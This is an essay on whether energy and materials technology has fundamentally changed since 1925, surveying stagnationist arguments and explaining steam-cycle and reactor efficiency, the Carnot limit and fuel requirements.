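# Has technology since 1925 changed the material basis of civilisation, and does it matter for long-run forecasts?

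## The claim, and what would count as a fundamental change

Technological stagnation means a lasting fall in the rate of technological progress, though not necessarily to zero. Since about 2010, economists, investors and historians of technology have argued over whether rich countries are stagnating in this sense. Part of the argument concerns the material basis of civilisation, meaning the energy sources, engines and bulk materials (such as steel, cement, plastics and ammonia) it depends on. Some writers claim that this basis has changed little in about a century. Coal and nuclear power stations boil water to drive turbines, freighters run on diesel engines, and builders construct cities from steel and reinforced concrete.

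The dispute bears on forecasts of the very long run. Astronomers who look for other civilisations commonly rank them on the Kardashev scale, by whether they use the power of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Many forecasts have humanity climbing this scale. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) estimates that people could settle elsewhere in the solar system and send probes to the nearest stars by about 2100. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil goes much further, and expects intelligence to spread out from the Earth and reorganise matter and energy until it fills the universe, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. Such forecasts concern how much space, energy and matter a civilisation can eventually use. Anyone who thinks that energy technology has stood still for a century has a reason to doubt them,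 and the question is how good that reason is.

### The argument and where it comes from

Set out in steps, the argument has three premises.

1. Energy technology today is in essence that of 1925.
2. Energy and materials set the bounds of what a civilisation can do.
3. A century without fundamental change is evidence about later centuries.

If all of these hold, long-run forecasts deserve less confidence than forecasters give them. This version of the argument combines parts from different writers, most of whom had other purposes in mind.

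The 2001 post *the year 2100*, on the physics teachers' mailing list Phys-L, comes closest to saying outright that a century had changed little. It finds hardly anything new in the previous hundred years of commercial energy production except nuclear and photovoltaic electricity, and says that a physicist of about 1900 would easily follow the physics of the industry. It also supposes that the next hundred years might bring no breakthrough, but as a deliberate worst case, not a prediction. An essay in Time (2010) gives the favourite example, that most electricity at that date came from a variant of the 1880s steam turbine, whether the heat came from coal, gas or uranium. A newspaper column, quoted on the architects' forum Archinect under the title *The age of technological revolution is 100 years dead*, goes through an ordinary day of razor, cotton shirt, petrol engine and Qwerty keyboard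 and finds nothing that had changed qualitatively in a hundred years.

The essayist Tanner Greer states most boldly the idea that energy limits what a civilisation can do. In *Comments on the Thiel Thesis, Part I* (2022), on his blog The Scholar's Stage, he treats wealth as energy consumption in another form. That is too strong, because Americans have grown much richer since 1979 while using less energy per head. But the argument doesn't require wealth and energy use to be the same thing. Moving a ship to another star takes a great deal of energy, whatever else a civilisation is rich in. *The Technological Indispensability Hypothesis* (2020), on Centauri Dreams, argues from history that steam power was the turning point in the human ability to harness energy on ever greater scales, and that later engines and motors would probably have achieved less without it. A 2021 post on the blog The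 Seneca Effect applies the same reasoning to interstellar travel. It argues that fission could drive a simple spaceship but probably could not power a civilisation able to explore the galaxy, while a fusion ship, burning hydrogen, could refuel almost anywhere. The blogger calls all this very speculative.

The inference from slow past progress to a limited future appears in the literature on extraterrestrial civilisations. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) suggests only that technology may approach a limit, and that humanity may be closer to that limit than it imagines. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), the astrophysicist Robin Corbet uses the idea to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He proposes that a modest number exist, all stuck on a technological plateau with no further leap comparable to the harnessing of electricity.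 He expects none of them to colonise much of the galaxy, even with robots. As signs that progress on Earth is already becoming more modest, he cites research on patents and scientific papers and the slowing improvement of computer chips.

Corbet's paper is the closest published work to this argument. He accepts that even present or near-future technology might reach the nearest stars, at great cost and very slowly, and he mentions a study of fusion rockets that could in theory reach 12 per cent of the speed of light. His civilisations are held back partly by a lack of motive. After a few encounters with others on the same plateau, they get bored, and they fear what self-copying probes might turn into. So his plateau limits how far civilisations spread only when combined with assumptions about what they want.

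Fisher and Severini, two political scientists writing about AI forecasts, argue that disputes of this sort depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, including beliefs about technology's long-term path. As a caution, they cite the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a law of acceleration from the rate at which coal output was doubling. By 1909 he was predicting that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams, like today's stagnationists, based his view of the long run on the energy record of his own lifetime.

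### Energy, power and engines

A joule is about the energy needed to lift a one-kilogram bag of sugar ten centimetres. Power is the rate at which something uses or delivers energy, and a watt is one joule per second. A kettle draws about 2,000 watts, and a large power station delivers about a billion. Vaclav Smil, an energy scholar at the University of Manitoba whose books inform much of this debate, put humanity's total power use at nearly 15 trillion watts in 2008, in a column for Project Syndicate. Corbet uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, in which Type I begins at 10¹⁶ watts, more than six hundred times Smil's figure. Each further type begins at ten billion times the power of the one before. Because the scale is logarithmic, the Earth still rates about 0.72.

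Primary energy is energy as it enters the economy, before losses in use, such as coal, oil, the heat of uranium, or sunlight turned to electricity. A prime mover is a machine that turns an energy source into motion, such as a steam turbine or a diesel engine. Most of the important ones are heat engines, which turn some of the heat flowing from something hot to something cooler into motion. In a steam cycle, water boils, the steam drives a turbine and condenses, and a pump returns the water to the boiler. Direct conversion means making electricity without a heat engine, as a solar cell does.

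In the same column, Smil distinguished primary energy from prime movers, a distinction the rest of the debate needs. He argued that the first civilisations of the Middle East and East Asia already knew every kind of primary energy except nuclear fission, and that a series of new prime movers set the modern world apart. James Watt's improved steam engine came in the 1780s, the water turbine in the 1830s, the petrol engine and Charles Parsons's steam turbine in the 1880s, and Rudolf Diesel's engine in the 1890s. The last on his list is the gas turbine, and engineers built its first working prototypes in the 1930s.

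### What the world had in 1925

All of those machines except the gas turbine were in use by 1925, as were aluminium smelting, alloy steels, reinforced concrete, and the alternators, transformers and high-voltage lines that together make an electric grid. A German factory had been making ammonia, the starting point of nitrogen fertiliser, from nitrogen in the air since 1913. According to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, many serious scholars before the Second World War agreed that the West was entering a second industrial revolution, which they attributed to electricity, the combustion engine and new materials.

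Few people had much of this technology in 1925. Time's *A whole series of giant leaps for mankind* describes a private telephone that was still largely a plaything of the rich in 1923, many rural areas without electricity, and radio enthusiasts tinkering with crystal sets at home. Anyone comparing 1925 with today therefore has to decide whether to compare what engineers knew how to build or what ordinary people used.

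Other technologies did not exist at all in 1925. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket a few months later, in March 1926. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939. Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in 1947 and demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954.

These absences matter because Smil makes exceptions for some of them. As Greer reports, Smil thinks only three twentieth-century advances, nuclear fission, rocketry and solid-state electronics, equal those of the decades before 1914. He allows that broadcast radio, television, plastics and gas turbines are contenders, but treats them mostly as commercial applications of older science. All three of his full exceptions arrived after 1925. They are awkward exceptions for a forecast about reach, because a civilisation needs rockets to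 leave its planet and something like fission for power far from the Sun, where solar panels give little.

### Engineers, sleepers and lists

Smil's best-known test is a thought experiment about engineers. He imagines showing the electric system of 1900 to the most accomplished engineer of 1800, who would be astonished and would understand almost nothing. Thomas Edison, George Westinghouse, Nikola Tesla and Parsons, however, would recognise nearly all the major components of a late twentieth-century grid, because the fundamentals had not changed. Smil adds that the best engineers from before the First World War would understand modern car engines, skyscrapers and radio traffic equally well. A reviewer in American Scientist (2007) describes a companion version, in which the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who died in 1794, visits 1910 and meets wonders he cannot explain, while Edison or the ammonia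 chemist Fritz Haber visits 2005 and understands most of what he sees.

This is a fair test of whether an expert could follow the machinery, but the result depends on which expert travels and what the hosts show him. Parsons would recognise the turbine hall of a nuclear station at once. The reactor would baffle him, because nuclear fission had not been discovered when he died in 1931. At a solar farm, he would see electricity generated without fire, steam or a rotating shaft.

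In *You Call this Progress?* (2015), a post on his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy imagines two ordinary people who each sleep for 65 years, one from 1885 to 1950 and the other from 1950 to 2015. The first wakes to cars, aircraft, radio, television, radar and atomic bombs. The second has to learn about mobile phones, computers and satellite navigation, but has some context even for those. Murphy thinks the first is obviously more bewildered. He also finds no new energy options since his birth in 1970, because solar, wind, geothermal, fission and fuel cells had all been demonstrated by then. He thinks the largest energy innovation of his lifetime is better ways of extracting fossil fuels. He cites space travel as evidence of retreat, since it took under 66 years to go from the first powered flight to the Moon, but by 2015 the United States could not launch a person into orbit. (It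 has been able to again since 2020.) He explicitly claims only that the pace of breakthroughs has declined.

His test supports a slowdown after 1950 or 1970, but it counts against the claim about 1925, because much of what bewilders the first sleeper, including radar, fission, the bomb and nearly all of television, belongs to the second half of that sleep. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer applies the test to almost exactly the dates at issue. He thinks a traveller from 1926 would find 1976 nearly unrecognisable, while one from 1976 would find 2026 quite familiar after a little orientation. deBoer believes in stagnation as firmly as any of these writers, and he also thinks colonising distant worlds is impossible. Yet by his account, one of the largest changes in history took place between 1926 and 1976.

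Greer's test, which doesn't involve the travellers, counts a technology as revolutionary if it brings new materials to build with, new ways to move what people build, or new sources of energy to power the building. Supercomputers fail, since in his view they only coordinate and adjust existing methods of production. Nanotechnology and bioengineered materials might pass. The advantage of this test is that it considers only the material basis. Very little from the last half-century passes, but starting in 1925 adds fission, the rocket, the jet, and most of the plastics now in use.

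Greer also retells a thought experiment of Smil's in which distant beings watch the Earth and care only about its physical state. They would notice farming, and then the end of the nineteenth century, when lights began to appear on the night side of the planet and brown and green land began to turn grey. But they would see most of the lights and concrete appear after 1925, when people built them. An engineer would therefore date the transformation differently from these observers.

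Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, was at first sceptical that technology had stagnated, but a timeline of major inventions changed his mind. In The Roots of Progress' *Technological stagnation* (2021), he describes being unimpressed by a test from Eric Weinstein, who invites people to take the screens out of a room and say how they know that it is not 1973. Crawford objected that the test relies on intuition, overlooks progress that may be happening in factories, power plants or oil rigs, and removes the field in which progress was occurring. He then sorted major inventions into manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, medicine and information. He found that every field was transformed between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s, but only information has been since about 1970. By his rough count, the world went from five simultaneous revolutions to one. He also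 listed expected revolutions that did not happen, including cheap nuclear power, supersonic travel for the middle class, a space industry after Apollo, a cure for cancer, and materials strong enough for a space elevator.

*If progress has stalled, we need to know why*, a later book chapter by Crawford, compares 1875–1925 with 1975–2025. The earlier period had the telephone and radio, the electrical industry, the combustion engine with its cars and aircraft, the first synthetic plastics and fertilisers, and the germ theory of disease. The recent one had the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone, but nothing to replace steel, concrete or plastic. The comparison is persuasive for the periods it covers, but it leaves out 1925–1975, which brought fission, the jet, the transistor and the solar cell, so it can't show that nothing fundamental has happened since 1925.

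### Three dates for the great change

Two rival chronologies underlie these tests. In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), Smil dates the great change to 1867–1914 and calls it the greatest watershed since settled farming began. He thinks the first industrial revolution mattered less than most historians do. By Greer's account, Smil holds that the ordinary Englishman of 1820 lived more like a peasant of 1500 than like a worker of 1900.

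The better-known stagnationists put the turn much later, at about 1970. The investor Peter Thiel says that progress has continued in the world of bits but slowed in the world of atoms, such as transport, energy and medicine. He blames a culture that has become averse to risk and hostile to science. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that, apart from the internet, material life was not so different from that of 1953. He expected the slowdown to end within about twenty years. The economist Robert Gordon concluded that American living standards improved faster from 1870 to 1970 than they have since. His explanation, as deBoer summarises it, is that the great improvements, such as the change from wells and outhouses to indoor plumbing, happen only once.

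The year 1925 falls between the two datings, and neither supports the claim as it stands. Smil's dating makes the century since 1925 a time of refinement, apart from his three exceptions. Gordon's places the years from 1925 to 1970 within the fastest improvement on record. The two accounts are compatible because Smil dates inventions and Gordon dates their effects on how people live, which can come much later. The Time essay notes that the steam engine pumped water out of British mines for nearly a century before anyone used it successfully in factories and transport, and that the petrol car of the 1880s reached most American families only in the 1920s and European ones in the 1950s and 1960s. The essay uses this lag to argue that any breakthrough made now will take decades to bring economic benefits. The lag also means that a solar cell from 1954 may only now be having its main effect, so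 it is partly too early to judge the inventions of the last hundred years.

The writers also disagree about causes, which matters for forecasting. *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, on the blog Knowledge Problem, divides the explanations into two kinds. In explanations like Thiel's, societies chose caution and could choose otherwise, while in those like Smil's, the leaps before 1914 were an anomaly and slow progress is the historical norm. Only the second kind suggests that a slow century is typical of those to come. The blog objects to Smil's view because nobody can know that the period before 1914 is unrepeatable without continuing to try to repeat it.

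### Source, conversion, scale and cost

Much of the disagreement comes from an unstated choice about the word "fundamental". An energy or material technology might count as fundamentally new for four separate reasons:

- **New source.** People draw on a primary energy or a raw material that they did not use before.
- **New principle of conversion.** The device turns energy or matter from one form into another by a physical process that no earlier device used.
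- **Greater scale.** People can use far more energy, material or movement than they could before.
- **Lower cost.** The device does an old job so cheaply that people use it in places where they previously could not afford to.

Four inventions give different answers.

| Invention | New source | New principle of conversion | Greater scale | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ammonia (1913) | Yes, for materials: nitrogen from the air in place of mined nitrate | Yes: a catalyst at high pressure | Yes, mostly after 1925 | Yes |
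| Jet engine (1930s) | No, it burns oil | Disputed: a new prime mover, but still a heat engine | Yes, mass air travel | Yes, per passenger |
| Transistor (1947) | No | Yes in electronics; it converts no primary energy | Vast for computing, indirect for energy | Yes, enormously |
| Solar cell (1954) | No, sunlight | Yes, direct conversion | Little for fifty years, large now | Yes, steeply since the 1970s |

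Dating a technology by its invention is misleading for ammonia. Ammonia synthesis was invented before 1925, so it would not count as a change since then. But farmers took up nitrogen fertiliser on a large scale in the decades after 1945, and by common estimates it now helps to feed about half of humanity.

Whether the jet engine counts as a fundamental change depends on how finely its principle is described. Described coarsely, it burns fuel, lets hot gas expand and takes work from it, as every combustion engine does. The economist John Kay, looking back from the end of the twentieth century, still gave a fair measure of its effect when he noted that people normally crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and could do it in six hours in 1969. A description coarse enough to make the jet nothing new does the same to Parsons's turbine and Diesel's engine, since both are heat engines like Watt's.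 The great break of 1867–1914 would then lose half its prime movers, though it would keep electricity, which was new on any description. A writer who dismisses the jet or the reactor as an old engine ought to apply the same standard to the 1880s.

Stagnationists disagree about the transistor. It is not a fundamental change by Greer's standard, but Smil, from whom Greer learned his pessimism, counts solid-state electronics among the three great exceptions.

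The criteria conflict most over the solar cell. By the standard in Smil's column it is not a new source, because people have always lived off sunlight. Murphy leaves it out because it existed before 1970, and the essayist in *Time* counted its age against it. But as a way of converting energy it is about the most radical item on the list, because it makes electricity without a heat engine or moving parts. Forecasters once expected more devices of this kind. Kay recalled that the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, had predicted power from thermoelectric generators and from magnetohydrodynamic ones, which draw current from a stream of hot conducting gas. Decades later most power still came from burning fossil fuels. The nuclear reactor is the opposite case, a new source feeding an old steam cycle. Someone who judges by source will call fission the one fundamental novelty since 1925 and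 solar minor, and judging by conversion reverses the two.

The claim that energy technology is essentially that of 1925 is strongest on conversion, since steam turbines and combustion engines still do a very large share of the work. Fission is an exception on source. The claim is plainly wrong on scale, because by Smil's figures the world used energy at about 0.7 trillion watts a century before he wrote and at about twenty times that rate in 2008. Conversion is arguably the criterion that matters least for forecasts of reach. A settlement on Mars needs enough energy that it can carry or collect, at a price someone will pay. Whether that energy passes through steam affects the weight and the waste heat, which are serious but ordinary engineering problems.

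### What recognising a machine proves

One of Greer's readers objected that, by the engineers' test, humans stagnate between ten and fifteen, since their organs stay in the same places and their biochemistry is nearly identical. This is a good objection because it separates familiarity of design from size of effect. Parsons would recognise every key feature of a modern turbine, but his first, in 1884, gave about 7.5 kilowatts, and the largest today give well over a million.

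Gains can also come from rearranging well-understood machines. In Resilience's *Are we there yet?* (2016), Bart Hawkins Kreps quotes Smil's figures for large stationary steam engines, whose typical efficiency rose from 6–10 per cent in the 1860s to 12–15 per cent after 1900. When factories replaced small steam engines with electric motors, the overall gain was typically more than fourfold. Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress* raises a related objection, that each technology grows slowly, then fast, then levels off, and overall progress is the sum of many such curves. An apparent pause may be a period when the newer curves have not yet begun to reinforce one another.

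The stagnationists have answers. Murphy grants that refinements such as the internet can be transformative, and says only that the underlying breakthroughs were in place before he was born. He adds that he could name three inventions from before 1950 for every later one a critic names. Crawford points out that stagnation is a relative claim, so a list of impressive advances can refute it only if it is compared with an equally careful list from the earlier period. Gordon would say that a machine has already delivered its largest benefit by the time it is refined. These are strong replies about living standards, and the reader's joke does not rebut them.

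Forecasts of reach also depend on how close today's machines are to their ceilings, the limits that physics sets and no refinement can pass. A machine that keeps its principle keeps its ceiling. If every known machine is close to its ceiling, a century of refinement without new principles bodes badly for the far future, and the fact that Parsons's turbine is still recognisable in a modern power station is a sign of the problem. If some machines are far below their ceilings, the absence of new principles matters much less. The reactor is the hardest machine to place, because the steam side of a nuclear station has been approaching its limits for decades, while the uranium side uses a source of energy that nobody in 1925 knew how to release.

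## The nuclear reactor compared with the steam engine

People now often say that a nuclear station is still a steam engine. A writer in The Conversation (2024) concluded that the steam age never really ended, and that fusion power, if it arrives, will use steam too. A critic of nuclear power wrote in The Fifth Estate, an Australian news site, that Parsons's turbine is "used largely unchanged" in modern power stations.

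Both are describing the part of the station that turns heat into electricity. Fission replaced a different part, the fire.

### The steam cycle

Raising the pressure of liquid water takes little work, because its volume barely changes. Steam at the same pressure does a great deal of work as it expands to several hundred times its volume. This difference lets a steam cycle produce more power than it uses. In *Design Concept of a Super Pressurized Water Reactor*, Schulenberg and Czifrus (2025) calculated that the steam-side pumps of a large plant would use 64 megawatts and the turbine would deliver 1,803.

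The commonest kind of reactor is the pressurised-water reactor, in which a sealed loop of very hot water carries heat from the uranium to a separate steam circuit. With the figures for French plants in Mines Paris' *Pressurized Water nuclear power plants (PWR)*, its steam circuit runs as follows:

1. Pumps push water into the boiler at high pressure. Heaters along the way have already warmed it to about 220 °C.
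2. In the boiler, which nuclear engineers call a steam generator, the water boils and leaves as steam at about 275 °C and 60 times atmospheric pressure.
3. The steam expands through rows of turbine blades and turns the generator. Partway through, at about 11 atmospheres, machinery removes the droplets that have formed and reheats the steam, because wet steam wears away the blades.
4. In the condenser, cold water from a river, the sea or a cooling tower turns the spent steam back into liquid. The steam's collapse leaves a near-vacuum behind the turbine, so that the steam still upstream expands further and does more work. The water then returns to the pumps.

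A coal station runs through the same steps, except that in the second, burning coal rather than water from the reactor heats the boiler. In a boiling-water reactor, the next most common type, the water boils around the uranium fuel and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

### The Carnot limit

How much of the heat a station can turn into electricity depends on temperature, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot found the rule in 1824. If a heat engine takes in heat at temperature T_hot and gives up its waste heat at T_cold, its efficiency cannot exceed

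1 − T_cold / T_hot

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The rule follows from the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy never falls. Heat Q entering at T_hot brings in entropy Q / T_hot. Entropy cannot build up in the engine from one cycle to the next, and work carries none away, so the waste heat has to remove all of it. A joule of heat carries more entropy at a low temperature than at a high one, so the engine can reject less heat than it took in. The least it can reject is Q × T_cold / T_hot, and the rest can leave as work.

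A water-cooled reactor supplies steam at about 565 K, and its condenser is at about 300 K. The limit on its efficiency is therefore 1 − 300/565, or 47 per cent. However good the turbine, at least 53 of every 100 joules from the uranium must warm the river or the air. Real reactors turn about a third of their heat into electricity. *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines* (Esposito, Kawai and colleagues, 2010) lists a limit of 50 per cent and an observed efficiency of 35 per cent for Doel 4, a Belgian reactor with unusually cold cooling water.

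Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. An engine reaches Carnot's limit only if it runs infinitely slowly, and then it produces no power. Heat flows through the wall of a boiler tube at a useful rate only when one side is hotter than the other, and this temperature difference wastes some of the heat's capacity to do work. A reactor's water also absorbs part of its heat well below the top temperature, because it enters at 220 °C.

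A well-known estimate of an engine's efficiency at maximum power is 1 − √(T_cold / T_hot). For Doel 4 it gives 29 per cent, six points less than the plant achieves. Johal (2016), in *Efficiencies of power plants, quasi-static models and the geometric-mean temperature*, compared the estimate with sixteen plants and found that some were more efficient than it predicts and others less. The square-root formula therefore describes typical practice and, unlike Carnot's formula, does not set an upper limit.

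### From Newcomen's engine to a modern reactor

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, built to pump water out of mines, barely used the pressure of steam. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the vacuum. Each stroke heated and chilled the same metal, which wasted most of the fuel. From dimensions in surviving records, Carr (2011), in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, calculated that the first engine delivered 4.6 horsepower, that typical Newcomen engines turned 0.8 per cent of the coal's energy into lifted water, and that the best one by the engineer John Smeaton reached 1.4 per cent. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) independently puts the coal burned per horsepower-hour at 45 pounds in the earliest engines, 30 after years of small improvements by their operators, and 17.6 after Smeaton. Assuming coal of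 the same quality, those figures imply efficiencies of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.3 per cent, so the two accounts agree well.

James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot. Carr's example, a Cornish mine engine of 1792, delivered 23.5 horsepower at 4.7 per cent efficiency. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*, which draws mostly on Smil, puts the efficiency of Watt's improved engine at only 2 to 3 per cent. Coal was expensive in Cornwall, so Carr may have picked an unusually efficient engine.

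Parsons's steam turbine had no piston. Inventors had long thought of blowing steam at a wheel, but Watt calculated in 1784 that the steam would have to leave the rotor at about 1,300 feet per second, and dismissed the idea as beyond any machine. As Technics History's *Steam Revolution* explains, Parsons sent the steam through a long series of rotors, so each took a little of the energy and could spin more slowly. His 1884 machine still turned 18,000 times a minute. According to Horseman (2024), in *Evolution of the Parsons land steam turbine*, the later machines of the 1880s consumed 21 kilograms of steam per kilowatt-hour, 17 per cent more than a good piston engine. That corresponds to an efficiency of about 6 per cent. Customers bought the turbines because they were small and seldom broke down. Twenty years later, British utilities had stopped ordering piston engines for central power stations.

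By the mid-1920s, the turbine was a mature machine. The Crawford Avenue station in Chicago ordered a 50-megawatt Parsons unit in 1922. Horseman gives its steam temperature as 750 °F (400 °C) and its cycle efficiency as 34.0 per cent, which leaves out heat lost up the chimney. Edgar Station near Boston used steam at 1,200 pounds per square inch when 300 was normal, and set a record by making a kilowatt-hour from each pound of coal, according to ASME's *Increasing the Magnitude of High-Pressure Steam*. A pound of good coal holds about four kilowatt-hours of heat, so the whole plant converted about a quarter of it to electricity.

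The table adds a large modern coal unit, Niederaussem K in Germany, with figures from *Options and Challenges of Steam Cycle* (2011). The Carnot limits all assume cooling at 300 K.

| Machine | Heat source | Hottest steam | Carnot limit | Efficiency reached | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Coal | about 100 °C | 20% | 0.5–0.8% | 3.4 kW |
| Watt's engine, 1792 | Coal | about 110 °C | 22% | 4.7% | 17.5 kW |
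| Parsons's turbine, 1884 | Coal | about 160 °C | 31% | about 6% (later 1880s machines) | 7.5 kW |
| Crawford Avenue, ordered 1922 | Coal | 400 °C | 55% | 34% | 50,000 kW |
| Niederaussem K, 2000s | Coal | 600 °C | 66% | 43% | 950,000 kW |
| Pressurised-water reactor, current | Uranium | 275–290 °C | 45–47% | 32–36% | about 1,000,000 to 1,700,000 kW |

The efficiencies are not all measured in the same way. For the two pumping engines, efficiency is the share of the coal's energy that went into lifting water. For the turbines of 1884 and 1922 and for the reactor, it is the share of the heat in the steam circuit that becomes electricity, and for Niederaussem it is the share of the coal's energy that reaches the grid. Parsons's first machine had no condenser and let its steam out at about 100 °C, which lowered the limit on its efficiency to about 14 per cent.

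Even so, the table shows that the reactor's steam plant is only about as efficient as the one Chicago ordered in 1922. The last turbines that Parsons personally supervised, at Dunston in 1930, reached 36.8 per cent, which is better than most reactors manage now. Calder Hall, an early nuclear station in England that started in 1956 with turbines from Parsons's company, ran on steam at 310 °C and converted 19 per cent of its heat, less than a Chicago turbine of 1912. Its builders mainly wanted plutonium for weapons. A present-day reactor reaches about 70 per cent of its efficiency limit, compared with about 60 per cent at Crawford Avenue, and its turbine is some thirty times larger.

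### Why a reactor's steam is cooler than a coal plant's

Water and metal, rather than fission itself, limit how hot a reactor's steam can be. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus fly apart with energies that correspond to temperatures far above any flame's.

In a pressurised-water reactor, the water touching the fuel has to stay liquid, because a film of steam would insulate the fuel rods and let them overheat. According to Mines Paris, the loop is kept at 155 bar. Water boils at 345 °C at that pressure, so it leaves the core at 325 °C to keep a margin. The steam on the other side of the boiler tubes must be cooler still, or no heat would flow into it, and it comes out at about 275 °C. A coal plant would then heat the dry steam by hundreds of degrees, but a reactor can hardly do so. Austin Vernon, who writes about the economics of energy technology, explains that boiling water takes up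 heat about ten times as readily as dry steam, so the extra heating would need a far larger boiler. The difference matters less in a coal furnace, because the flame is much hotter than the steam.

Raising the pressure slightly would be dangerous. Schulenberg and Czifrus calculate that the hottest fuel rods pass 1,374 kilowatts through each square metre of surface, and that the insulating film forms at 2,140 kilowatts when the pressure is about 150 bar. At 200 bar, there would be no margin left. Above water's critical pressure of about 221 bar, liquid and steam are no longer distinct and the problem is milder, so they propose skipping the dangerous range and running at 250 bar. Steam would reach 350 °C, and the efficiency would be 38.9 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for a simplified version of the current American AP1000 design. But the metal tubes around the fuel would reach 410 °C,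 which is difficult for the zirconium alloys now in use. Stainless steel would survive, but it absorbs more neutrons, so the reactor would need more highly enriched fuel. IAEA's *HP LWR* describes a more ambitious European concept, which aims for water at 500 °C and a net efficiency of almost 44 per cent. Schulenberg and Czifrus do not expect anyone to build such reactors soon.

Other coolants avoid the problem. Pioro (2013), in *Nuclear Power as a Basis for Future Electricity Production in the World*, lists British reactors cooled by carbon dioxide, which make steam at about 560 °C and reach 42 per cent efficiency, and a Russian one cooled by liquid sodium, with steam at 505 °C and 40 per cent. So engineers matched the steam temperatures of ordinary coal plants decades ago. Vernon still treats the British reactors as a warning, because they were expected to be cheaper than American and French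 ones but turned out to be complicated to build and expensive to run. Another explanation for the dominance of water, mentioned on the blog Nintil, is that military secrecy and subsidies locked the industry into water-cooled designs early.

According to Mines Paris, each kilogram of a reactor's cool steam does about 60 per cent less useful work than steam in a coal or oil plant, so a reactor needs much more of it. The last turbine stages are therefore up to 7 metres across and must spin at half the usual speed to stay intact. Because the steam is cool, a 1,500-megawatt unit also needs two 370-tonne devices to dry and reheat it.

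### Turbines and reactors up to 2026

Horseman's history of the Parsons company describes steady refinement. Engineers replaced copper and brass blades with steel ones, raised steam temperatures as better alloys arrived, and from the 1980s used computer simulations of the flow to shape the blades. The average efficiency of American fossil-fuelled plants rose from about 4 per cent in 1900 to 39 per cent in 2023, according to Visualizing Energy's *Power plant efficiency since 1900*, but the efficiency of coal, oil and nuclear plants levelled off in the 1970s.

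Natural gas accounts for the gains since then. In a combined-cycle plant, gas burns in a gas turbine at up to about 1,650 °C, and the exhaust is hot enough to boil water for a steam turbine. The best of these plants convert over 60 per cent of the fuel's energy. The gas turbine's blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and survive because makers grow them as single crystals, coat them in ceramic and bleed a film of cooler air over the surface. Davidson and Webber report in *The New Dawn of Turbomachinery* (2026) that each further percentage point has lately taken several years to gain. They expect more from turbines that run on carbon dioxide compressed until it is nearly as dense as a liquid. These could be a tenth of the size of conventional turbines and raise a plant's efficiency by up to 10 per cent, though immense challenges remain.

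Since the 1980s, according to Schulenberg and Czifrus, reactor designers have packed in more and thinner fuel rods, raised enrichment to 5 per cent so that fuel lasts longer, and made the newest plants able to contain a melted core without requiring an evacuation. Most of their work has not concerned steam. Operators have made a larger difference. Nintil estimates that better procedures and retrofits have almost doubled the electricity the same reactors produce, because the plants stand idle much less.

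Some newer designs do not use water as the coolant. Vernon describes plans by three American companies. TerraPower would store heat from a sodium-cooled reactor in molten salt and sell the power when demand peaks, Oklo would build a small reactor with a carbon dioxide turbine, and Radiant would build a helium-cooled reactor that fits in a shipping container. He points out that prototypes of these types date back about sixty years. China put a helium-cooled station, HTR-PM, into commercial operation in December 2023. Its steam reaches about 567 °C, as hot as in many coal plants. All of these designs use heat engines, and the Chinese station still uses a steam turbine.

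An article in The Conversation names high-temperature fuel cells, at up to 60 per cent efficiency, as a possible successor to steam once they last longer and cost less. But a fuel cell uses the chemical energy of hydrogen or methanol, while a reactor produces heat. Fuel cells can therefore replace a gas plant, but they can replace a nuclear plant's turbine only if the reactor's heat is first used to make hydrogen.

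### The fuel for one gigawatt for a year

A plant that delivers one gigawatt of electricity for a year produces about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules (10⁹ watts × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds).

A good coal plant, at 40 per cent efficiency, needs 7.9 × 10¹⁶ joules of heat for this. Power-station coal gives about 24 million joules per kilogram, so the plant burns about 3.3 million tonnes. The coal yard at Edgar Station held nearly 300,000 tons, which would last such a plant about a month.

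A reactor that is 33 per cent efficient needs 9.6 × 10¹⁶ joules of heat for the year. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 200 million electronvolts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. A kilogram contains 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms, and fissioning all of them releases 8.2 × 10¹³ joules, over three million times as much as burning a kilogram of coal. The year's supply is about 1.2 tonnes of uranium-235, which as solid metal would make a cube 40 centimetres on a side.

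No reactor runs on pure uranium-235, and none splits every atom. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction. In practice, a gigawatt-year takes about 20 tonnes of enriched fuel, made from about 200 tonnes of natural uranium. The enriched fuel still amounts to only a few lorry loads a year, whereas a coal plant with the same output needs a trainload of coal every day.

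The difference is obvious to users who must carry their fuel. Davidson and Webber note that power reactors run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, and submarines for many years. The newest American submarines carry enough fuel for their whole service life of about 33 years. No ship in 1925 could run for nearly as long without refuelling, however good its turbines were.

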